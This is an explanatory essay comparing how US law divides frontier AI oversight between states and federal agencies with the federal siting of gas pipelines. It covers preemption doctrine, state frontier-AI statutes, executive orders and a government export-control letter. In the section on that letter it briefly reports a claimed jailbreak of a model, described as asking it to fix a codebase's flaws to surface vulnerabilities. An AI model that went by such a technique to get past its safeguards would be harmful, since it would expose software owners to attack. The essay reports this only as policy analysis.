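# What energy siting preemption battles teach about allocating AI oversight across government levels

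## What is preemption, and why compare AI oversight with energy siting?

Preemption occurs when the law of a higher level of government displaces state or local law. In the United States, it has become central to the dispute over who should oversee frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A handful of companies build these models in a few places, but the benefits and harms can reach people anywhere, so a state legislature has reason to care how a company across the country tests a model before release. Federal officials also have a claim to oversight because some of the gravest risks, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons, concern national security. Towns and counties are involved too, since someone has to decide whether a data center may be built on a given piece of land.

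Members of Congress have tried more than once to preempt state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1 (Hung, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, 2026). A later bipartisan House proposal would preempt state laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A Senate draft would override state laws and also let the federal government block the release of unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither proposal has become law.

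### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". It requires judges to apply a valid federal law over a conflicting state law, but gives Congress no extra power to legislate. In the Supreme Court case *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), Justice Samuel Alito sorted such conflicts into three types and gave an example case for each.

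- In express preemption, Congress writes the displacement into the statute: the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from making laws "relating to rates, routes, or services" of the airlines it covered.
- In field preemption, federal rules fill a subject so completely that they leave no room for state ones: Arizona could not add its own registration rules for foreign nationals, even rules that matched the federal ones.
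- In conflict preemption, the two laws pull against each other: federal law forbade makers of generic drugs to change an approved label, a state's injury law in effect required them to add a warning, and the state law gave way.

Conflict preemption is the hardest of these to predict. *Federal Preemption*, a primer from the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, describes two types (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes 2023). In the first, a company cannot obey both state and federal law. The Supreme Court has found this even where the company could have avoided the conflict by not selling the product. In the second, the company can obey both laws, but the state law obstructs a federal goal. Justice Clarence Thomas has rejected this second type, arguing that it lets judges strike down state laws to serve policy aims that appear nowhere in the federal text.

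Even a carefully worded preemption clause does not settle which state laws are displaced. In a 2000 case about car safety, the Court displaced state injury claims that the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover. Judges sometimes start from a presumption that Congress did not displace the states' ordinary powers over health and safety, but Adkins and colleagues found that the Court had invoked it inconsistently, and lower courts disagree about whether it still applies to express clauses. Rubenstein, in *Federalism & Algorithms*, a study of how American federalism applies to AI, doubts that the presumption gives a clear answer for frontier models. Protecting residents from harm is a core state function, but a state rule for the most powerful models would surely affect national interests.

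How much room states keep depends on whether Congress sets a floor, which lets them adopt stricter rules than the federal one, or a ceiling, which does not. If a federal law gave AI developers fifteen days to report a serious incident, a floor would let a state require a report within three days. Under a ceiling, fifteen days would be the rule everywhere. Congress has used mixtures too. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) describe how it let states enforce federal nutrition label rules but not alter them, and how in 1967 it overrode state limits on car emissions but allowed California alone to seek a waiver. Congress can also protect some state laws with a savings clause, which lists what the federal law leaves in force. The clause's effect depends heavily on its exact words, according to a Duke University guide (2022).

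### What Congress and the President cannot do

*Murphy* matters for AI mainly because the Court refused to count a 1992 federal statute as preemption. The statute made it unlawful for a state to authorize sports betting but did not make the betting itself a federal crime. When New Jersey repealed its own ban for casinos and racetracks, the sports leagues sued, and the state won.

The Court held that a preemption provision must rest on a power that the Constitution gives to Congress, and that judges must be able to read it as a rule for private actors, because Congress may regulate individuals but may not give orders to state legislatures. The betting provision failed the second condition because only a state could violate it. Someone who opened a betting business, with or without a state's permission, would not have. The provision was therefore a direct command to the states, which the Court's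 anticommandeering rule forbids. One of Alito's reasons for the rule was that voters know whom to credit or blame when Congress regulates, but not when a state acts on orders from Congress.

A clause's wording does not decide whether it is valid preemption. The airline statute also reads like an order to the states, but the Court accepted it because in effect it gave airlines a federal right to set their own fares and routes, subject only to federal constraints.

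The ten-year AI ban of 2025 looked much more like the betting law. It forbade states to enforce laws regulating AI models and systems but set no federal rule for AI companies, and Rubenstein judged it almost certainly unconstitutional for that reason. Congress might try to cure the defect by declaring that developers have a federal right to build and release models. Rubenstein argues that such a right must be more than a by-product of the ban on state action, or the distinction between the two would disappear, but grants that the line can be hard to draw. So under *Murphy*, Congress must enact some federal rule for companies if it wants to remove the state ones, but that rule need not be demanding.

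Congress has mostly gone further than this minimum in the past. Fu and Phillips-Robins reviewed how it handled earlier technologies, from aviation to genetically modified food, and found that it does not typically displace state law without a substantive replacement. They add that writing the federal rule often shows Congress which state powers it needs to remove.

A president acting alone has less power over state law. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws relied on a litigation task force, reviews of state laws and the threat of withheld federal funds, according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026). None of these displaces a state law, because an executive order only instructs the executive branch, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *Executive Order on AI*. A federal agency can displace state law through a binding regulation,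 Rubenstein notes, if Congress has given it authority over the subject and the regulation survives in court. Steptoe's statement that only Congress can preempt is therefore slightly too strong. Voluntary guidance cannot displace state law, so an agency that chooses it because it is easier to defend gives up the power to preempt.

Congress can also enlist the states if it leaves them a choice. Under cooperative federalism, national, state and local governments run a program together within a framework set by federal law. The Court's standard example is the federal law on surface coal mining, which let a state either run the program to federal standards or leave federal officials to run it at federal expense. Lawyers call this conditional preemption, because federal law displaces the state's own rules only if the state stays out. Congress can offer money too, on conditions that are clear, related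 to the program and not coercive. The Court upheld a weaker form of cooperative federalism in a 1978 law that required state utility commissions to consider federal standards for retail electricity but let them reject every one.

### When Congress is silent

If Congress passes nothing, states may regulate within limits that courts infer from Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce. These limits are known as the dormant Commerce Clause. A state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses to protect its own. Under the *Pike* test, named after a 1970 case, it also may not impose a burden on interstate trade that is clearly excessive compared with the local benefit.

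Until *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it was unclear whether a state law could fail simply because it controlled what companies did in other states. California, which imports most of the pork it eats, had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, including pigs raised in other states. Pork producers argued for a near-automatic rule against state laws that in practice control commerce outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule. As the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) explains, the majority thought it would endanger a great many ordinary state laws.

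The justices divided on everything else. Five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate trade, and six thought judges could properly weigh such burdens against local benefits. Five justices nevertheless voted to uphold California's law, on conflicting grounds. Justices Sotomayor and Kagan accepted the weighing but saw no substantial burden, while Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought no court could measure producers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty.

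The ruling leaves states considerable freedom to regulate AI. A statute like Colorado's AI Act, which binds developers that do business in the state, will change what those developers do everywhere, but Rubenstein reads *National Pork* to mean that this effect does not by itself make such a law unconstitutional. The justices did not say what happens when two states impose contradictory requirements on the same company. AI companies and their allies warn about this conflict most often, and for now their surest remedy is an act of Congress.

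The Court was once much quicker to block state regulation, which left some electricity sales unregulated. In 1927 it held that Rhode Island's utility commission could not revise the price at which a Rhode Island generator sold power to a Massachusetts company, because the sale was national in character. Massachusetts could not regulate the sale either, and no federal agency had the authority. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federalism and the Electricity Markets* (2025), Congress in 1935 gave power over interstate transmission and wholesale sales to a federal commission, the predecessor of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Siting is the decision whether and where a facility may be built, and Congress left the siting of power lines to the states.

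### Why energy siting?

The dispute over that division has continued on and off ever since, and it resembles the one over AI. A pipeline or power line serves customers across a region, while the people beside it live with the construction and the risk. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a principle from economics that power over an issue should go to the most local government able to manage it and to bear all the effects of its decisions. Neither local nor federal control of siting fully satisfies that principle, because a county that refuses a line does not pay the higher prices at the far end, and a federal commissioner who approves it does not live next to it. Similarly, a state that writes rules for frontier models burdens users in other states, and a state that writes none may expose them to risk.

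Energy also has the kind of technical regulator that many people want for AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear facility, something Fu and Phillips-Robins think most state agencies couldn't do. They also note the complaint that the commission has slowed innovation far more than safety justifies, and they warn that a single AI regulator could become a bottleneck too.

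Aviation, medicines and food labels offer precedents too. Energy is more useful because several divisions of authority have operated in it side by side, for decades, so that their results can be compared. The comparison has limits, the plainest being that a model, unlike a pipeline, does not stay where its builder put it. The main arrangements are these:

- For interstate gas pipelines, FERC alone decides, and its certificate, a finding that the public convenience and necessity require the line, lets the holder build and take private land on payment of compensation.
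- For interstate power lines, states decide first, and FERC has backstop authority, which it can use only after a state has failed to approve a line or has refused.
- For federally licensed projects that discharge into a state's waters, the state can stop the project by denying water quality certification under section 401 of the Clean Water Act.
- For nuclear power, the federal commission regulates radiation safety, and states decide questions such as need and cost.
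- For wind and solar farms, other power plants and data centers, states and local governments decide, and they fight among themselves over who has the last word.

Adkins and colleagues observe that supporters of preemption usually promise uniform rules and expert regulators, while opponents point to state experimentation and to governments that are more accountable to their citizens. These are largely claims about how institutions perform, and they can be tested against the energy record in three respects.

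Speed is the time from an application to a decision the applicant can act on, including any litigation. A permit that an agency grants in one year and a court strikes down in the third therefore does not count as fast.

Accountability means that affected people can learn the reasons for a decision, take part before officials make it, and obtain review while review can still change the outcome. This definition is broader than the concern in *Murphy* that voters should know whom to blame. A landowner who wins in court after the company has buried its pipe knows whom to blame, but the ruling comes too late to prevent construction.

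Oversight is credible when the body responsible has the legal power, expertise and will to act, and when others can challenge its decisions. A body can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, a state attorney general may have the power and will to sue but no staff who can judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, while a federal testing office may have that expertise but no authority to stop the model's release.

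## Who oversees frontier AI now?

As of December 2026, Congress has passed no law that specifically regulates frontier models. California has such a law in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. The federal executive branch has acted without Congress, through two presidential orders, an export-control letter to one company, and requests that developers have followed.

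### What the states require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, and legislators in New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from it. The three laws share their basic definitions, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), a comparison of the state laws with a House draft, published by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. They cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies whose annual revenue exceeds a set threshold ($500 million in California).

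The harms they target are nearly identical too. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the common definition of a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack that no human supervised.

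A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it judges whether a model has become dangerous, what it does if one has, and how it protects the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it) from theft. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days. When a company releases a new model, it must also publish a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and assessed risks. But it does not need anyone's approval, so a company that publishes its framework, follows it and reports honestly can release a model that state officials think is dangerous.

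The laws differ mostly in their deadlines, penalties and audits:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
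| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California and Illinois shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public will also be able to report incidents in Illinois, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Legislators amended the Illinois act so that residents cannot sue under it, according to the local news report *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Rewind 93.5). Only the attorney general can seek penalties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

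The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer that only just passes California's revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. But the total could grow, because the state laws do not clearly cap penalties for a continuing violation, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out.

Illinois goes furthest in checking what companies write. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes it as the first state AI law to require independent auditors. The auditor assesses whether the developer has complied, and the lead auditor signs the report. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It also sends the redacted copy to the state, and it keeps the full report for as long as the model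 is deployed plus five years. State enforcers therefore start with the same redacted copy as the public and would have to obtain the full report from the developer.

California sends incident reports to the office that coordinates its response to earthquakes and wildfires. Illinois chose its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which also regulates radioactive materials in the state. That agency has some experience supervising a dangerous technology, but inspecting a hospital's radiation sources is poor preparation for judging whether a language model could help make a pathogen. Illinois does at least require large developers to pay proportionate fees to cover the cost of administering the act.

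Crowell & Moring's alert *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have created "what is essentially a national framework". This is partly right, because people in any state can read a framework that a company publishes for California, and developers are unlikely to run a separate safety process for Illinois. But until January only one of the three laws binds anyone, and all three mostly require disclosure. They would also be the first laws displaced if Congress adopted the pending House draft, which targets state laws on model development.

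### Federal efforts to stop the states

Congress came closer to removing state AI laws in the summer of 2025 than it has since. The House passed a ten-year ban on state laws that restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, exempting laws that make AI easier to deploy. Supporters cut the period to five years to try to save the ban, but the Senate struck it from the budget bill in July, and states kept legislating. Connecticut, for example, now requires employers who announce mass layoffs to disclose whether AI was involved, and Virginia has ordered a study of independent bodies that could verify AI companies' safety practices.

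President Trump's order of December 11, 2025 pursued some of the same goals without Congress. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also asked the administration's advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. The draft was not to displace state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms, and this exemption matters for the comparison with energy. One argument suggested for the task force, that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, became harder to win with after the Supreme Court's ruling on California's pork law.

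Colorado has been the main test. Its 2024 AI Act dealt with "algorithmic discrimination", AI output that might lead to decisions that disfavor people in matters such as hiring and lending, rather than with frontier AI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in April 2026, and the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. On May 14 the state replaced the act with SB 26-189, which covers automated decision-making technology and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal news site LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The litigation continued, and in October *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended and that Weiser would hold a hearing on October 26 on rules for the new act.

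Colorado gave up its AI law within about six weeks of being sued, but this isn't clear evidence that the federal strategy worked. The state's legislators had been unhappy with the act well before the lawsuit and had already postponed it once, in 2025. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a new federal proposal against state AI laws singled out the Colorado statute, even though the state had already repealed it.

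The case is also little guide to how SB 53 or laws modeled on it would fare, because a law requiring companies to prevent discriminatory output raises different constitutional questions from one requiring them to publish a safety plan.

### A voluntary review run by security agencies

The federal government has meanwhile built its own review process. In an order of June 2, 2026, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full, Trump gave agencies 60 days to design it. He put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian government networks, in the lead.

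1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests that measure how good a model is at cyber operations, and use it to set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building crosses that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, and a model that does is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
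4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30-day period ends when the model is released to partners, so the public may wait longer. The order's threshold depends only on cyber ability, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens, even though the three state laws were written for that kind of model.

Trump also specified that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Another clause provides that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. Such clauses are routine, but this one means that a company that objects to the NSA director's decision cannot use the order to challenge it.

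A month later, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several weaknesses in the order. A major developer could decline to take part, the threshold could turn out too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money, so agencies must carry it out with existing appropriations. The Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse it is supposed to run, which coordinates finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. The report also found it unclear what resources the technical work would have, including developing the tests.

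The June order gave a smaller part to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian office that already tested advanced AI models for the Commerce Department. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI giving it access to major new models before and after release. Under the order, the institute's director has a consulting role. Days after Trump signed it, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter issue *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The older agreements had not promised public results, so outsiders never had a right to them. Still, published evaluations were one of the few ways for a state official or a rival laboratory to check federal judgments about a model.

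### The export-control letter of June 12

Ten days after the order, the government showed that it did not need a voluntary process to take a model off the market. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using the company's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

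The letter gave no details of the national security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the technique turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak. It argued that if the government recalled a model over every finding of this kind, no frontier company could release anything. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. Because the government gave the company only verbal evidence, outsiders could not compare the two accounts.

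The government then eased the controls in stages. On June 26, it approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs*. Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

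It is unsettled whether any of this was lawful. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, examines the letter's legal basis. Export rules let the Commerce Department inform a single company, confidentially and in writing, that it needs a license for a particular transaction. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to every foreign national. It also relied on the concept of a "deemed export", under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as shipping it to that person's home country.

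A deemed export requires a "release" of technology. Someone who uses Fable over the internet sends and receives text, but never sees its weights or code. The department explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories do this. The essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. An engineer can, with much work, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program as a deemed export.

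A legal technology company challenged the directive in federal court on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left little time for a ruling to help the users who had lost access.

The order took effect within hours, a speed no energy regulator is likely to match, but it did badly on accountability. The company learned of the decision when it was final and received no specific reasons, and the public learned of it from the company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and the government confirmed it through an unnamed official.

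### Is this a licensing system?

OpenAI's next release suggests that other companies drew conclusions from the letter. On June 26, at the government's request, the company launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The government cleared a broad release on July 8.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), written for the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, technology policy specialist Adam Conner argues that these events add up to a license requirement in all but name. Conner concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime. But the government now sets the standard for a model, influences who gets it early, and decides when the public may have it, and a company that refuses knows what happened to Anthropic. Conner also points out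 that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate Defense Department dispute, which makes it harder to trust that the June letter was only about security.

"Licensing" may not be the right word. The government has compelled a company only once, and it reversed itself in under three weeks. OpenAI agreed to a request. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Axios' *AI+ Government* perhaps describes the situation better as a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in one company at a time without clear rules, since a license applicant at least knows what to submit and what the test is.

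That may be why the companies want something more formal. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in late June that Anthropic and OpenAI had both pressed the administration to write down a review process. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, technically grounded process set by statute. Some critics think the absence of such a process is deliberate. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the June order continues the administration's preference for broad executive discretion over ordinary rulemaking.

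### The framework nobody can read

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework by August 1 but has not published it. Ten weeks later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, could still only list what was unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

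The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. It objected in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and to whom, with no outside oversight. The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, but on October 30 the government withheld everything it had found.

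Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a blog post based on the letter and list of withheld records that Protect Democracy posted, counts 30 records and 60 pages. The framework itself is a seven-page document dated July 31. The government claims that unauthorized disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

Another 28 records are messages to AI laboratories, nearly all emails, that list the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The earliest is from June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and more than a month before the framework was finished. Officials were therefore approving users for particular models while the rules for doing so were still in draft. This is fairly strong evidence for Conner's view, at least about early access.

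The last record concerns legal authority. Protect Democracy asked for documents identifying the legal basis for the framework. The government pointed to the president's unsigned May 24 draft of an executive order on AI security, which it also withheld. By contrast, an agency that licenses pipelines or reactors can name the statute that authorizes it. Existing national security law may offer a good argument for the framework, but a developer or state would need to know what that argument is to test it.

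Oversight is oddly divided between the states and the federal government. The states have published their rules, but no state can stop a release, and none has shown that it can evaluate a model. The federal government has classified tests and has shown that it can make a model unavailable worldwide in an evening, but it won't say what rules it follows. State laws don't fill that gap because they bind companies, not federal agencies.

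### The European division

The European Union's AI Act divides oversight by subject. The European Commission alone supervises the makers of general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. If a company builds a product on its own model, the Commission's AI Office can supervise the product too. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its maker up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge the fines before the EU's Court of Justice. The act is close to a federal ceiling for models, because it generally stops member states from adding restrictions that it does not itself allow, which would leave little room for a national version of SB 53.

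## What happened when one federal agency decided on gas pipelines?

The United States has regulated interstate gas pipelines through a single federal commission since 1938, much as Europe now supervises general-purpose AI models through a single body. The commission, now called FERC, decides which pipelines companies may build and along which route.

### Why Congress took the decision from the states

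By the early 1920s, drillers had found large gas reserves in Texas, Oklahoma, Kansas and Louisiana, far from the cities of the East Coast. Any pipeline to those cities had to cross several states, and state legislatures and regulators blocked several of these projects. Klass and Rossi (2017), in *Reconstituting the Federalism Battle in Energy Transportation*, link these refusals to gas shortages, layoffs and shutdowns.

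Congress also worried about monopoly power in the consolidating gas industry. The Natural Gas Act of 1938 gave FERC's predecessor authority over interstate gas prices and sales and required companies to obtain a certificate before building pipelines.

A company with a certificate still had to acquire land for its pipeline. If an owner refused to sell, the company depended on state eminent domain law, and some states would not let it use that power. Klass and Rossi blame the influence of coal and railroad interests, which stood to lose business to gas. According to the Senate's report on the problem, another reason was that some states denied the power to pipelines that distributed no gas within their borders. Those states had a point, since their residents would have given up land to heat homes elsewhere. In 1947 Congress gave certificate holders the power of eminent domain, so they could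 go to court and take the strip of land they needed in return for compensation.

In 1988 the Supreme Court confirmed that federal regulation under the Natural Gas Act covers the whole field of interstate gas rates and facilities, which leaves states little independent authority. A state can argue before FERC and appeal its decision, but it generally cannot overrule a certificate. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that Iowa could not impose its own rules on how companies restore farmland after laying pipe. FERC encourages companies to cooperate with local officials but maintains that state and local law may not "prohibit or unreasonably delay" an approved project. The main exceptions come from three federal environmental laws, one of which gives states authority over water quality certification.

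### From first filing to construction

Before the federal process for a large pipeline begins, the company looks for customers. It holds an "open season," inviting gas shippers to sign long-term contracts. Projects without enough support go no further, according to the Interstate Natural Gas Association of America (INGAA).

1. **Pre-filing.** The company studies possible routes and holds open houses, and FERC staff collect comments on what the environmental review should cover. This stage is voluntary and lasts at least six months. Nobody can become a formal party to the case yet, because there is no application.
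2. **Application.** The company submits route maps, construction plans and studies of the alternatives. Anyone may comment, but only people who successfully apply to intervene become parties, with the right to appeal later. The hearing takes place on paper, without witnesses or cross-examination.
3. **Environmental review.** FERC generally prepares a full environmental impact statement for a major project and gives the public at least 45 days to comment on the draft. The company may pay for a contractor to help write it, but FERC picks the contractor and answers for the result.
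4. **Certificate.** The commissioners first ask whether the market needs the pipeline, and the shippers' contracts are the usual evidence. They then weigh its benefits against the harm to landowners, communities, the environment and competing pipelines. Almost every certificate carries conditions, such as obtaining all other federal permits before construction.
5. **Notice to proceed.** Once the company has met those conditions, a FERC official authorizes it in writing to start building.
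6. **Rehearing.** A party that objects to the certificate must first ask FERC to reconsider, within 30 days. FERC then has 30 days to act on the request.
7. **Appeal.** The party has another 60 days to petition a federal appeals court, which relies on the record FERC has compiled and hears no new evidence.

The steps can overlap. A company can reach the fifth while its opponents are still at the sixth, because a certificate takes effect at once. Its conditions delay construction, but they do not stop the company from using eminent domain while it waits for other permits. FERC regards this as a practical necessity, since otherwise every project would have to wait for the slowest agency. Requests for rehearing and appeals do not suspend the certificate either, unless FERC or the court orders it.

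Small projects are exempt from most of this. A company with a "blanket certificate" can carry out eligible work costing up to $14.5 million after giving affected landowners 45 days' notice, and it need not notify FERC or the wider public. For work costing between $14.5 million and $61.65 million, FERC publishes a notice and allows 60 days for protests.

### How long approval takes

FERC has approved gas pipelines in 18 months on average, according to *Clearing the Path for Power* (Blaug and Nichols, 2025). Blaug and Nichols are both former FERC senior attorneys, but the group that commissioned their report had a stake in its findings. Americans for a Clean Energy Grid, a coalition of utilities, developers, environmental advocates and labor interests, wants more high-capacity power lines, and the report recommends similar federal powers over those lines.

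Blaug and Nichols took the 18-month figure from one sentence in the introduction to Sercy and Cavert (2024), *Siting, Leasing, and Permitting of Clean Energy Infrastructure in the United States*. The two reports are not independent, since the Niskanen Center, a think tank where Blaug and Nichols are now senior fellows, published both, and Sercy and Cavert's also recommends that FERC decide on interstate power lines.

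A better source is GAO's *Pipeline Permitting* (2013), which Blaug and Nichols cite in support. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the public records of projects that FERC approved between January 2010 and October 2012. Projects that used pre-filing averaged 558 days from the start of pre-filing to the certificate, while those that began with an application averaged 225 days. GAO calculated these figures itself because FERC did not track its time frames, saying that such data would be of limited use.

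So the headline figure is sound for a period of less than three years that ended in 2012, but too low for long pipelines since then. Blaug and Nichols list 14 pipelines of at least 100 miles that have received certificates since 2015, with the time each took from pre-filing to certificate. The quickest took 20 months and the slowest, the 564-mile Atlantic Coast Pipeline, took 45. The average was about 27 months, which is still quick for a project crossing hundreds of properties and streams, but about 50% longer than the headline figure.

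Older figures are hard to compare with these because they are measured from a later starting point. GAO's *Natural Gas* (1991) found a median of 331 days for processing 125 approved applications, and 40 percent of them took more than a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Interstate Natural Gas Pipelines*, from January 2015, put the average review at roughly 12 months. No statute limits how long FERC may take. A bill before Congress that year would have set a 12-month deadline for projects that used pre-filing, and the CRS report warned that agencies might then refuse some permits simply because they had run out of time.

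FERC also depends on other agencies. In 2005 Congress made it the lead agency for coordinating all the federal approvals a pipeline needs and let it set a schedule for them. INGAA's *Expedited Federal Authorization of Interstate Natural Gas Pipelines*, based on a law firm's survey covering 51 projects, found that the share of other agencies' approvals that came late then rose from about 8 percent to 28 percent. The later projects may have been harder, and pipeline companies supplied the data. But FERC cannot force another agency to meet its schedule. Companies can sue over a delay but seldom do, partly because they want to stay on good terms with the agency and partly for fear that it will refuse the permit.

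Blaug and Nichols also repeat the figure of 14,600 miles of interstate pipeline built between 2000 and 2011. They quote it from Klass and Rossi, who cite a Congressional Research Service report and a 2011 report by the INGAA Foundation, the trade group's research arm. Miles of pipe are easy to count, so the industry origin is not much of a worry. It is harder to say how much of the building federal siting caused. Hydraulic fracturing opened up huge reserves in Pennsylvania and elsewhere in the late 2000s, and companies would have wanted new pipelines under any legal system. Klass and Rossi argue more modestly that a streamlined federal process let the industry expand when new supplies appeared, as it had between 1950 and the 1980s. The best check on that argument is the slower growth of power lines, which still need approval state by state.

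### How often FERC refuses

Between 1999 and 2019, FERC approved 474 pipeline projects and rejected two, an approval rate of 99.6 percent, according to a count cited by Blaug and Nichols. The Delaware Riverkeeper Network, an environmental group, had alleged in a court brief that FERC voted for pipelines 100 percent of the time over 30 years. The two rejections make that claim slightly wrong, but they are little evidence that FERC was skeptical of the projects it reviewed.

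FERC's defenders say its approval rate is high because projects without customers never apply, and because pre-filing gives companies at least six months to move a route or redesign a crossing before the commissioners see the proposal. This is plausible, and many regulators who consult early with applicants refuse few of them. But a very lenient regulator would have the same approval rate. Telling the two apart would require knowing how many proposals companies withdrew or substantially changed because of objections, which the approval count doesn't include.

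There is some evidence that FERC will punish bad conduct. In 2017 it approved about 511 miles of pipe for Rover Pipeline but denied the company the blanket certificate that companies routinely receive, because Rover had bought and demolished a historic property along the route while its application was pending. The penalty took away a convenience but did not block the pipeline.

Given FERC's approval rate, a landowner can usually realistically hope only for a different route or better conditions. Someone who wants to stop a pipeline altogether has to go to court, and until 2020 FERC largely controlled when a court could hear the case.

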